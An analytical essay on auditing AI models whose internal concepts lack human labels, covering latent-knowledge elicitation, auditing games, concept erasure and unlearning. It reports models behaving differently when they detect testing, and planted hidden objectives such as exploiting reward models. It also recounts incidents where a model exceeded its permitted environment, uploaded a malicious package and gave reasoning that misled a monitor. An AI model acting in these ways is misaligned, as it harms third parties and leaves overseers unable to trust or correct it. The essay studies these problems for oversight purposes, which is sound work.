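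The first step is less secure for open-ended testing, where assessors let a model act freely and then read the record. They may notice behaviour they weren't looking for, but they still won't know which distinction produced it. The second step concerns only a possibility, since nobody has yet confirmed a case in a language model. The conclusion is modest, because an unexamined cause may be harmless. Pierucci and colleagues call the familiar categories indispensable and want to add to them.

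### Judging by outcomes

An assessor might reply that she doesn't need to examine every cause, because people worry about what models will do and can describe that in ordinary words. Stealing a password or poisoning a patient is harmful whatever happened inside the model. In Cappelen and Dever's story, people knew that lives were getting shorter before any system found the factor behind it. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, because they could see that it worked.

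This is a good objection, and for many purposes it is decisive. An assessor who could see and judge everything a model would ever do would not need its concepts. But she sees only a small sample. A drug trial also relies on a sample, but patients outside the trial have much the same bodies as the patients in it. The situations a model meets after release may differ from the tests in ways that affect its behavior. To predict what it will do, she needs some idea of the rule it is following.

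### Two rules that pass the same tests

Suppose an insurance company uses a model to decide claims. The model should pay a claim if the policy covers it and refuse it otherwise. Let K be a machine concept that nobody has managed to label, and consider two rules the model might have learned:

- Rule 1: refuse a claim if the policy doesn't cover it.
- Rule 2: refuse a claim if the policy doesn't cover it or if K is present.

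| Covered by the policy | K present | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | In the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Pay | Pay | Yes |
| No | No | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| No | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Pay | Refuse | No |

The assessors tried hundreds of claims, but none of the covered ones happened to have K, so the model gets a perfect score whichever rule it follows. An assessor who had the concept K would see that the tests included no covered claims with K, and would add one. Without the concept, she has no reason to think anything is missing, because by her own categories she has tested both covered and uncovered claims.

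She can reduce the risk by testing more claims at random. Suppose one claim in 5,000 is covered and has K. The chance that 1,000 random claims include none of these is

(1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If the model follows rule 2, it will wrongly refuse about 200 people in every million claims. If the assessor tests 15,000 random claims, her chance of missing the problem falls to about 5%, even if she doesn't know that K exists. So far this supports the objection, but the calculation assumes that later claims will resemble the tested ones. If a storm or a new type of policy made K ten times as common, she could no longer use the old results to estimate how many people the model would wrongly refuse.

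A test can also be unrepresentative because a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Pierucci and colleagues cite Schoen and colleagues, who found that models could take fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly that they were in an evaluation, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training but has other aims.

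### The diamond in the vault

If a model represents something the assessor can't see, perhaps she could train the model to report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is difficult with a story about an AI system that operates the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera would show if the system carried out a given plan. The system then chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people.

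A plan that replaced the diamond with a fake could look as good as one that kept it safe. But the predictor would have to take the replacement into account to predict the video correctly. The engineers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple plans, where people can be sure of the right answers.

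Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator translates what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person who watched the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, and people can't supply correct answers for those cases. If the training answers contain even occasional human mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies them.

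The problem has the same form as the insurance example, but here we can state both rules. The diamond story doesn't involve a missing concept either. Christiano and colleagues point out that people understand what it means for a camera to show what is really in the room. They expect an honest reporter to work out each human concept from the predictor's concepts. For example, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while people ask only whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The reporter can locate the diamond and check which description applies. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes learning this kind of mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

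A concept without a human counterpart makes the mapping harder, partly because a direct translator answers the questions people ask, and people can't ask about a concept they lack. Suppose doctors ask a reporter attached to the system in the lifespan story whether a patient has a disease, whether anyone has injured him, and whether he has been exposed to a poison. The reporter answers no each time. Every answer could be an honest translation, and the patient could still have the factor that shortens lives.

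Training a reporter to mention the factor would require examples that people had labelled correctly, and they have none for this factor. The doctors could instead train the reporter to volunteer anything important, but then they would have to judge its explanations. They would tend to reward explanations that made sense to them, which a human simulator is good at producing.

There may also be no exact translation. If the system's categories only partly overlap with "disease", the question "Is the patient ill?" may have no answer that conveys what the system represents. "Yes" would suggest that a doctor could find an infection or a damaged organ, and "no" would suggest that nothing was wrong. Engineers could still prefer the less misleading answer, but they would no longer have a clear standard for telling an honest reporter from one that says what people expect.

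### Work on elicitation since 2025

The problem is still open even for concepts that everyone has. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one natural approach can't guarantee success. In their example, an AI system reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports contain temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but people also ask whether the sun was shining, which neither the developers nor the system can observe. The developers can reward correct answers about the measurements, but they can't check answers about sunshine.

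According to the theorem, no training strategy that gives feedback and depends only on what a system does is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Much as in the vault, a system that predicts how the evaluators will judge an answer can earn as much reward as one that reports its beliefs.

The word "certain" matters, because honest systems might still be the usual result. The theorem also leaves room for methods that examine a system's internal activity. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that everything anyone asks about already has a name, and that each question is about the value of one named variable. Their impossibility result therefore arises even without concepts that people can't name.

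Several recent methods do look inside the model. *MechELK* (2026) finds a direction *v* in a model's activity that is associated with what the model knows, and strengthens it while the model answers:

*h* → *h* + λ*v*

Here *h* is the model's activity at one layer and λ is the size of the change. The method tunes λ on a small set of questions for which the researchers already know what the model should reveal. They couldn't make such a set for a concept they lacked. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. This model beat the other interpretability methods at extracting secrets that models had been trained to conceal. It also matched or beat the best methods that don't use a model's internals on two of three tasks. For one secret, a single word, success meant producing a word that people knew.

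*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a model to report on itself through a second persona, which can use the model's internal states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under oversight of varying quality, in the hope that it will learn what an ideal evaluator would want and act on this after release. Such an evaluator might well have concepts that people lack, but people would have difficulty checking whether the model had learned the evaluator's preferences or only extrapolated from human ones.

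### Auditing games

Researchers use auditing games to test how well people can uncover what a model is hiding. One group plants something in a model, and another tries to discover it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model on 52 false claims about reward models, the systems that score answers during training, including a claim that they prefer recipes containing chocolate. The planted objective was to exploit these supposed preferences, which further training taught the model to hide. Four teams then investigated the model, and Marks and colleagues reported that three found the hidden objective.

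Later work recovered some of the individual claims automatically. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens whose scores change after further training. On a public reproduction of the model, it found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims. For example, one claim was that reward models score Spanish answers higher when they mention a colour, and the method found colour words when run on Spanish text.

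These are impressive results, but the planted objective can be stated in a sentence, and the teams only had to find an idea they already understood. The same is true of a much larger set of tests, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many openings for the audited model to complete.

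Two details of the set-up would make a concept without a human counterpart very hard to find. Another language model decided whether a guess matched the planted behaviour, so the agent could succeed only by describing it in words. And the tool based on sparse autoencoders passed on results only where the active features seemed to share a theme. Sheshadri and colleagues discarded the rest as probable noise. Most of it may well have been noise, but a single unfamiliar concept could look exactly the same. (The tool gave little benefit even for the familiar behaviours.)

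An auditing game could test the harder case. Researchers could train a model to misbehave whenever a small network with random weights gives the input a high score, choosing a network whose rule nobody can summarise. Auditors would then have to predict which new inputs would make the model misbehave, and would get no credit for a plausible description. The misbehaviour would still be planted, however, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with ones that arise on their own.

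### What a model says it believes

Assessors could also read the reasoning a model writes while it works. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In July, Anthropic had explained the first three incidents by saying that Claude seemed to think its targets were simulated, because it regularly said so in its reasoning. In the September assessment, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

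In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Investigators showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the surrounding record, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly treated the new evidence as real.

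The investigators also replayed parts of the run with changes. Just before the model committed to uploading the package, they gave it stronger evidence that it was on the real internet. It then said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. With or without that evidence, it went beyond its permitted environment in about 45% of replays. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. So for much of the run, the model's statements about whether the target was real had little connection with its actions.

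The incidents involve the ordinary ideas "real", "simulated" and "permitted", so they aren't evidence of a concept without a human counterpart, as Pierucci and colleagues also say. Even so, the investigators couldn't establish what the model believed was real, simulated or permitted. They used natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activity into text, and found signs that the environment was real in 19% of the actions where the model's reasoning called it simulated. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because these texts can contain invented claims. If it is this hard to tell whether a model believes the internet is real, it would be even harder to check an explanation that relied on a concept the investigators lacked.

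*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of what models report. It inferred a model's beliefs from many of the model's responses, then tested how well a single stated probability could replace them. For the best models, that one number kept over 90% of the predictive power, but it did much worse for weak models. Reports that are good on average can still fail seriously in particular runs. At one point, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% when the investigators asked why it was carrying on.

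Stated reasoning can mislead an automated assessor too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

The tests before release had not predicted any of this. None had combined mixed signs of a simulation with a task that had no permitted solution. The insurance company's tests had a similar gap, since they included no covered claims with K. But here everyone involved had the concepts needed to describe the missing combination, so such a test could be added after the incidents. With K, an assessor would know only that certain refusals had been wrong.

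### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes assess a result without understanding how a machine reached it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions. According to Pierucci and colleagues, about ten thousand AI agents exchanged millions of messages to produce it. No person could follow all of them, but the announcement included a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for solving the problem, described the problem as "apparently settled" and said its formal evaluation was continuing.

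A Lean proof may introduce many strange definitions. Checking the proof doesn't require understanding them, because the program only checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. People still have to trust the program and make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant and that the proof adds no assumptions. They can do this if the theorem uses only concepts they have. They could therefore know that a result is true even if a machine concept they lack is essential to its proof.

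Assessors can get a similar guarantee for a model for some narrow claims. Suppose the insurance company wants no payment above £10,000 to go out without a manager's approval. An ordinary program can check the amount and the approval before it releases the money, and engineers can prove that the program works regardless of what concepts the model used to reach its decision.

The company can't protect people with valid claims in the same way. Whether a policy covers a burst pipe may depend on what "sudden" means and on whether the owner is telling the truth, so nobody can state the condition precisely enough for a proof. Tests cover only the cases that somebody ran, rather than every case to which a theorem applies. For most of the harms that people worry about, assessors have no theorem, only a standard they can apply to one outcome at a time.

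### Auditing by designation

An auditor who can't label a concept may still be able to pick it out and track it. Suppose she finds K as a direction in the insurance model's activity, using criteria like those Pierucci and colleagues propose for locating a stable structure and showing that it matters. Deciding whether a policy covers a claim might take an expert an hour, so checking 100,000 old claims would take about fifty years of full-time work. Measuring K on all of them takes only computing time. If K is strongly active on 60 claims, the expert can check those in less than two weeks. If 20 of them are covered but the model refused them, the auditor has found the missing row of the table without knowing what K represents.

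This may be the most useful thing about designation, because human categories had given her no reason to look at those 60 claims together. But designation works only for a feature she has already located, and if a developer retrains the model, she has to check that the same direction still has the same role.

She can also measure what K does. She takes ten covered claims that the model pays, strengthens K on each, and counts how many it now refuses. As a control, she strengthens random directions by the same amount. To weigh the results, Pierucci and colleagues suggest comparing two hypotheses with a Bayes factor:

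BF = P(results if K has its own effect) / P(results if any equal disturbance would do the same)

Suppose random changes make the model refuse one covered claim in ten, and the auditor's hypothesis is that strengthening K makes it refuse half of them. If it refuses six of the ten, the factor is

(0.5⁶ × 0.5⁴) / (0.1⁶ × 0.9⁴) ≈ 1,500.

The result is about 1,500 times more likely if K has the effect she proposed. (A full analysis would average over a range of possible effects chosen in advance.) She now has good evidence that K can cause refusals, which she could not have got from a list of refused claims.

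Finally, she can limit how far the company relies on K. Its software could send a claim to a person whenever K exceeds a set level, or cap K at that level. Removing K altogether is more drastic and has its own risks. She can also estimate an upper bound on how common K is. If K is never active in *n* randomly chosen claims, she can be 95% confident that it is active in fewer than about 3/*n* of all such claims. For 3,000 claims, that is one in a thousand.

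These findings cover only the claims she sampled and the outcomes she chose to measure. K might also affect how the model writes to customers, and she wouldn't know unless she looked. She also can't easily tell which new situations resemble the old ones in the way that matters, since that depends on what K represents. The limit of one in a thousand would no longer hold if the company began to insure farms.

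A low reading for K doesn't rule out problems elsewhere in the model either. Another feature might produce the same refusals, and a different sparse autoencoder might have divided the activity differently or missed K. Even the finding that K has no label is provisional, because the next person to read the 60 claims might see what they have in common.

The auditor could report that K was strongly active on 60 of 100,000 claims, that strengthening it makes refusals more likely, and that a person now reviews every claim where it is strongly active. She could not certify that the model decides claims based on the policy alone.

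## Retiring a concept that humans cannot express

If K makes the insurance model refuse valid claims, the company may want the model to stop using K. Retiring a concept means deciding that people or machines should no longer use it, and making sure that they don't. People have retired many of their own concepts and could usually explain what was wrong with them, but nobody can explain what is wrong with K because nobody knows what it represents.

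### How people retire concepts

Chemists gave up phlogiston because it didn't fit what they measured. Many metals turn to powder when heated in air. According to the theory, the metal loses phlogiston in the process, but anyone with a good pair of scales could check that the powder weighs more than the metal did. Some defenders replied that phlogiston had negative weight. In the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier explained the extra weight by something the metal takes from the air, which he later named oxygen, and over the following decades most chemists stopped using the older concept.

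A concept can also be defective in itself. In *Replacing Truth*, Scharp (2013) argues that truth is an inconsistent concept. If snow is white, we may infer that "snow is white" is true, and if the sentence is true, we may infer that snow is white. Both inferences seem harmless, but together they produce a contradiction when we apply them to "This sentence is not true". Scharp proposes two replacements. Ascending truth allows the first inference, and descending truth allows the second. He wants them for certain theoretical purposes, and people can go on saying "true" where the difference doesn't matter. Even a defect this serious doesn't force anyone to retire the concept. Some philosophers agree that truth is inconsistent but don't propose to replace it, and Scharp argues against them.

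Philosophers call the project of assessing and improving concepts conceptual engineering. Cappelen (2018), in *Fixing Language*, takes it to be about the meanings of words and calls it "a process we have little or no control over". On his view, meanings depend partly on things outside speakers' minds that speakers can neither examine nor control, so even an excellent argument against a word might leave everyone using it as before. Fischer (2025), in *Conceptual control*, treats a related problem as empirical and asks how well competent speakers can reason with a new sense of a word after someone has explained it.

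Engineers can change any number in a trained model, which seems to give them much more control, but they still have to specify the concept, justify removing it, and verify that it is gone. Nobody seems to have worked out how to do all this for a concept without a human counterpart. Conceptual engineers write about concepts that people have, and researchers who remove information from models usually begin with something they can name. Pierucci and colleagues do write about concepts that people lack. They want to constrain and monitor these concepts before anyone understands them, but they don't discuss when to retire one.

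### Specifying the target

One precise way to remove a concept from a model's activity is linear concept erasure. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, start with activations that somebody has marked according to whether the concept is present. They then edit every activation *x* by the formula

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average activation. *W* rescales the activity so that it varies equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the part along directions in which the activity varies with the marks, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result.

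Suppose the activity consists of two uncorrelated numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that *W* changes nothing. Half the examples have the concept and are marked +1, and the rest are marked −1. Each number's covariance with the mark measures how much the two tend to rise and fall together. It is 0.3 for the first number and 0.4 for the second, so the direction to remove is (0.3, 0.4), or (0.6, 0.8) scaled to length 1. The activation (2, 1) scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along this direction. LEACE subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6).

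Before the edit, the average activation is (0.3, 0.4) for examples with the concept and (−0.3, −0.4) for examples without it. After the edit, both averages are (0, 0). Belrose and colleagues prove that when the averages are equal, no linear classifier can detect the concept better than one that always gives the same answer. Of all the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance.

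The guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of detector. If half the examples with the concept had a value of −1 and half had a value of 1, while every example without it had a value of 0, both groups would average 0, but a detector could still identify the concept by measuring distance from zero. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit could hide a concept from every nonlinear detector without damaging the rest of the activity, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

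*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) treats the eraser LEACE, and a later method that also preserves the information needed for a chosen task, as special cases of a broader framework. But in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that fitting any of the erasers they consider requires examples labeled for the concept.

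If the concept is in grade (c), people who have learned it from examples can mark the cases, as a grandmaster might mark chess positions. If it is in grade (d) or (e), only the machine can. The auditor of the insurance model could mark a claim +1 whenever K is strongly active and −1 otherwise, which requires her to designate K but not to label it.

These marks don't have to be perfect. If a tenth of them are wrong at random, the covariances in the example shrink to 0.24 and 0.32, but they still point along (0.6, 0.8), so LEACE makes the same edit given enough examples. Systematic errors are worse. Suppose the detector for K also responds to claims typed in capital letters, much as the coffee feature responds to "coffin", and the covariances become 0.4 and 0.3. LEACE then removes the direction (0.8, 0.6), and the averages for claims with and without K remain 28% as far apart as before. Someone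 reading the marked claims would notice this error if the concept were familiar, but nobody can tell whether the capitals are an error or part of K.

The auditor could avoid marking examples by deleting the direction she has located. She would then know exactly which part of the model she had removed, but the model might also represent the same distinction elsewhere.

Machine unlearning, which adjusts a model's weights instead of editing its activity, also needs a target. Researchers usually specify the target as "forget data", a set of texts or pictures whose influence the model should lose. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) applies unlearning to deprecated software functions, which programmers should no longer use. The reason for removing them is easy to state, and anyone who knows the functions can recognise code that calls them. The paper stresses that the choice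 of forget data determines what a method is expected to remove. There may be no suitable set for K, because the model could have learned it from slight regularities in millions of ordinary documents, none of which is about K.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for cases with a precise forget set. If *D* is the training data and *F* the forget set, the result should be roughly indistinguishable from a model trained only on the rest:

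Unlearn(model trained on *D*, *F*) ≈ model trained on *D* without *F*

They think much of what researchers call unlearning is really suppression, which means editing or training a model to refuse. A policy defines the target of suppression, and somebody has to decide where that target ends. A ban on help with bombs, for instance, might or might not cover general chemistry. Retiring K would also be suppression, but the company couldn't discuss where K's boundary should lie. It could only choose a level of activity above which K counts as present.

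### Bad effects and stated reasons

The auditor can count K's effects without knowing what it represents. Suppose she removes K from a copy of the model and reruns last year's claims. The copy pays 20 valid claims that the original refused. It also pays 35 claims that the policy doesn't cover, which K had helped the original to spot. Whether the copy is better depends on how much worse it is to refuse a valid claim than to pay an invalid one, which the company can decide in ordinary terms. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad, removing K is worthwhile, since 20 × 2 is more than 35.

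This is a reason to remove K, but a weaker one than chemists had for giving up phlogiston. It covers only the claims she reran, and a different mix of claims next year could reverse the result. Chemists didn't have to test phlogiston on every metal, because they knew what the theory implied about burning in general. They also knew that the fault lay with phlogiston itself, whereas K might be either a bad concept or a good one that the model uses badly. If K accurately picks out houses with ageing pipes, the company should use it to warn customers instead of refusing their claims.

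People can also dispute a reason once it is stated. The chemists who gave phlogiston a negative weight answered the objection to it poorly, but everyone could see what the objection was. With K, people can only produce more results that support or challenge it.

There may be a way to criticise a concept that needs neither a label nor a record of harm. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to judge a way of dividing up experience by how much repetition it introduces. Roughly,

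excess = total length of the separate descriptions − length of a single description of the whole

where each description is as short as possible. Hu mentions that Greek astronomers once had different names for the morning star and the evening star, which later turned out to be the same planet, Venus. Two separate accounts would repeat a good deal. If dividing insurance claims by K produced a large excess, that would be some reason to look for a better division, whatever K represents.

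However, there is no general way to compute the shortest description of something, so in practice the measure relies on estimates. It also measures only how economical a concept is. A concept that picked out customers who never complain might be economical and accurate, but an insurer that used it to choose which claims to refuse would be doing something much worse than using a redundant concept.

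### Keeping what nobody understands

Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the most valuable AI may be valuable because it can think in ways that people can't. If so, removing every concept that nobody understands would be a mistake. AlphaZero would presumably play worse without the chess concepts that grandmasters struggle to learn. In Cappelen and Dever's story, if the concept of the unknown factor were deleted, people would still die early from the same cause, but no system would detect it.

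The argument is strongest when people can check results and reverse mistakes. A chess program that uses a strange concept loses a game at worst. If a strange concept affected hospital doses, the concept's good record would cover only the cases tested so far, and a patient might die before anyone noticed a problem.

Some decisions also require more than accuracy. If the company refuses a customer's claim because K was high, she can't dispute that reason the way she could dispute that her pipe had been leaking for months. Even if K were right every time, the company would owe her a reason she could answer. This is an argument against using K to refuse claims, but K could still help the company decide which houses to inspect.

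The company could also ask the model what K is for. Suppose the model answers that K marks signs of fraud. The auditor can test this label like any other, by checking whether fraud investigators can use it to predict where K will be active. If they can, K has a human counterpart, and the company can debate whether the model handles suspected fraud properly. If they can't, the label fails the test, even if it sounds reasonable.

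The model's account should carry about as much weight as the tests it passes. Anthropic's withdrawn explanation of the Claude incidents is a warning against giving it more. A model trained to give satisfying explanations may have learned to produce one for K, whether or not it is true. But the account takes little effort to obtain, and the auditor may find something in it she hadn't considered. If it includes a warning that removing K will let fraud through, she can test that by removing K from a copy of the model.

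### Whether the concept has gone

After the edit, the auditor has to find out whether the model has lost K (deletion) or has only stopped showing it (suppression). Many methods presented as deletion seem to achieve only suppression. According to *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a language model's scores on the removed material can collapse while its internal representations remain intact. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which rephrased questions or a little further training brought supposedly forgotten material back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls verification a key challenge for the field.

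In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested twelve methods for making an image classifier forget a class, such as birds, on two collections of photographs. For each method, they used a sparse autoencoder to find features specific to the class in the original network, then restored those features in the network that was supposed to have forgotten it. For eight of the methods, restoring the features in at least one layer raised accuracy on the forgotten class above 80% on both collections. One of the eight was retraining the network without any pictures of the class. The retrained network recognised no birds until the researchers restored the features, and then it recognised more than 95% of them.

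Jang and colleagues attribute this to the network's pretraining on a much larger set of images. Retraining on a small set didn't remove what the network had learned from the larger one. Only a method that resets some of the layers stayed at 0% throughout. The test may make the other methods look worse than they are. It takes the class's features from the original network and amplifies them, so part of what returned may have come from the test itself.

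A probe's failure to find a concept can mean even less. LEACE makes a concept undetectable to linear classifiers on the data used to fit it, so a linear probe trained on the same data was bound to find nothing. He and colleagues show that a concept can also remain detectable within groups. They applied LEACE to the lists of numbers that networks produce from chest X-rays, to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. The lists still had to be useful for diagnosing a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with such a tube. Across all patients, predictions of the tube from the edited lists were less accurate than guesses based on the diagnosis alone, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

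He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear methods when the two properties are associated. An eraser that equalises the averages across all patients must either leave traces of the tube within the diagnosis groups or destroy the linear information about the diagnosis. Their own eraser equalises the averages within each group instead, so someone has to choose the groups. That choice was easy for chest tubes and collapsed lungs because people know why they go together. With K, the auditor would have to try one grouping after another without knowing whether she had tried the right one.

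New claims pose another problem, because she can no longer use the edited model to tell which of them have K. She could keep a copy of the original model, use it to pick out the new claims with K, and check whether the edited model still treats them differently from other claims with the same cover. She therefore needs a model that still has the concept to verify that another has lost it. If anyone destroyed that copy for safety, she could no longer run the check.

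Information can also survive outside the model. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude from a survey that evaluating a model isn't enough to show that information has been removed when the system also stores information elsewhere, or when developers keep updating it. For example, an AI insurance agent might keep sorting past customers by K because its notes on them sort them that way.

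Retiring a concept doesn't always require deleting it, however. Chemists who stopped using phlogiston to explain burning still knew what it was, and historians use the word today. If K remained in the network but never influenced another claim, the company would have what it wanted. But suppression may not last. Chemists would have needed a new argument to go back to phlogiston, whereas a model might start using K again after routine further training, and nobody would notice unless they were still measuring it.

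### Damage to other concepts

Quine held that we test our beliefs together, not one at a time, a view called holism. When a prediction fails, some belief has to change, but the failure doesn't determine which, and changing one usually requires changing others. Supporters of phlogiston, for example, thought that a metal was a compound of phlogiston and the powder left after burning. Lavoisier's chemistry reversed this, treating the metal as the simple substance and the powder as the compound. Chemists couldn't give up phlogiston without also changing their concepts of metal and air.

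Removing a concept from a network can change others for a similar reason, since the model may compute one concept from another. It can also change them because their directions can overlap. In the two-number example, suppose that a second concept lies along (0, 1). Removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) turns (0, 1) into (−0.48, 0.36), so a later step that reads the second number gets 0.36 instead of 1. Chemists who dropped phlogiston could think about what else had to change, but erasing a direction doesn't adjust the rest of the network to compensate.

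How much removing a concept damages a model depends on the concept. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the final layer of a language model, its accuracy at predicting people's professions from short biographies fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they removed parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. Removing parts of speech from a larger model, Pythia 12B, made its predictions worse than those of a rule that guesses each token from its overall frequency.

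Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested directly whether shared structure causes unlearning to damage other knowledge. They trained six small language models on English Wikipedia, using a training method that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees, and then made each model unlearn biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the least separated model lost about four times as much other knowledge as the most separated models under two unlearning methods, but only about 1.3 times as much under a third. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have changed more than the separation, but the data and unlearning methods were the same for all six models.

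Facts can be entangled in ways that people wouldn't expect. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearns "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. The figure compares changes to the model's weights, not how often it forgets each fact. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) describes a trade-off in image generators. Some methods for removing "horse" let horses return when a prompt mentions only their usual surroundings. Stronger methods prevent this but spoil pictures of donkeys and zebras.

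Researchers have begun to predict such problems before removing anything. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) uses a fact's connections to the rest of a model's knowledge to predict whether the fact will survive unlearning. Given one fact that survived and one that didn't, its best predictions ranked the two correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *PreUnlearn* (2026) examines whether signals available before unlearning can predict the damage to other knowledge.

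These tests measure damage to things that people can name, such as donkeys, Madrid and professions. If removing K damaged another concept without a human counterpart, no such test would measure it. The auditor would see only that the model had become slightly worse at something, and perhaps not until much later.

### Restriction, replacement and retraining

The company may not need to remove K. It could block K's influence on decisions about claims and leave the rest of the model alone. Scharp similarly wants to replace the concept of truth for some purposes and let people keep it for others. To restrict K, the company has to designate it but doesn't have to label it, and it can reverse the restriction if someone finds a good use for K. The restriction doesn't stop the model from using other features that carry the same information, so the auditor would have to keep comparing decisions about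 claims with and without K.

Replacing K with a nearby human concept would give the company something it can explain. Suppose most claims with K come from damp houses. Engineers could train the model to use damp instead, and customers could then dispute whether their houses were damp. But the model would lose whatever K detected in dry houses, which may have been the useful part. The replacement might also be superficial. Yoon and colleagues count this kind of change as editing, which overwrites a model's behaviour without removing the influence of what it learned.

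According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, methods that guarantee the same result as retraining from the beginning are infeasible for large language models. Even with unlimited money to retrain, the company wouldn't know which documents to leave out. A new model trained on the same data might learn K again in a different place, and the auditor would have to find it from scratch.

Engineers could instead apply an eraser like LEACE during training, using the old model to mark examples of K. Belrose and colleagues raise this possibility for concepts in general, but say it is not yet known whether training would bypass the constraint by encoding the concept in a nonlinear form. Researchers could look for a hidden version of a familiar concept by writing new examples of it, but they would have to get new examples of K from the old model.

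Restriction therefore seems the best first step in most cases, because it takes little effort and preserves the evidence. Removal makes more sense when even rare use of the concept could do serious harm. But in those cases the company also most needs to know that K is gone, and if it can't establish that, it shouldn't use the model for the decision at all.
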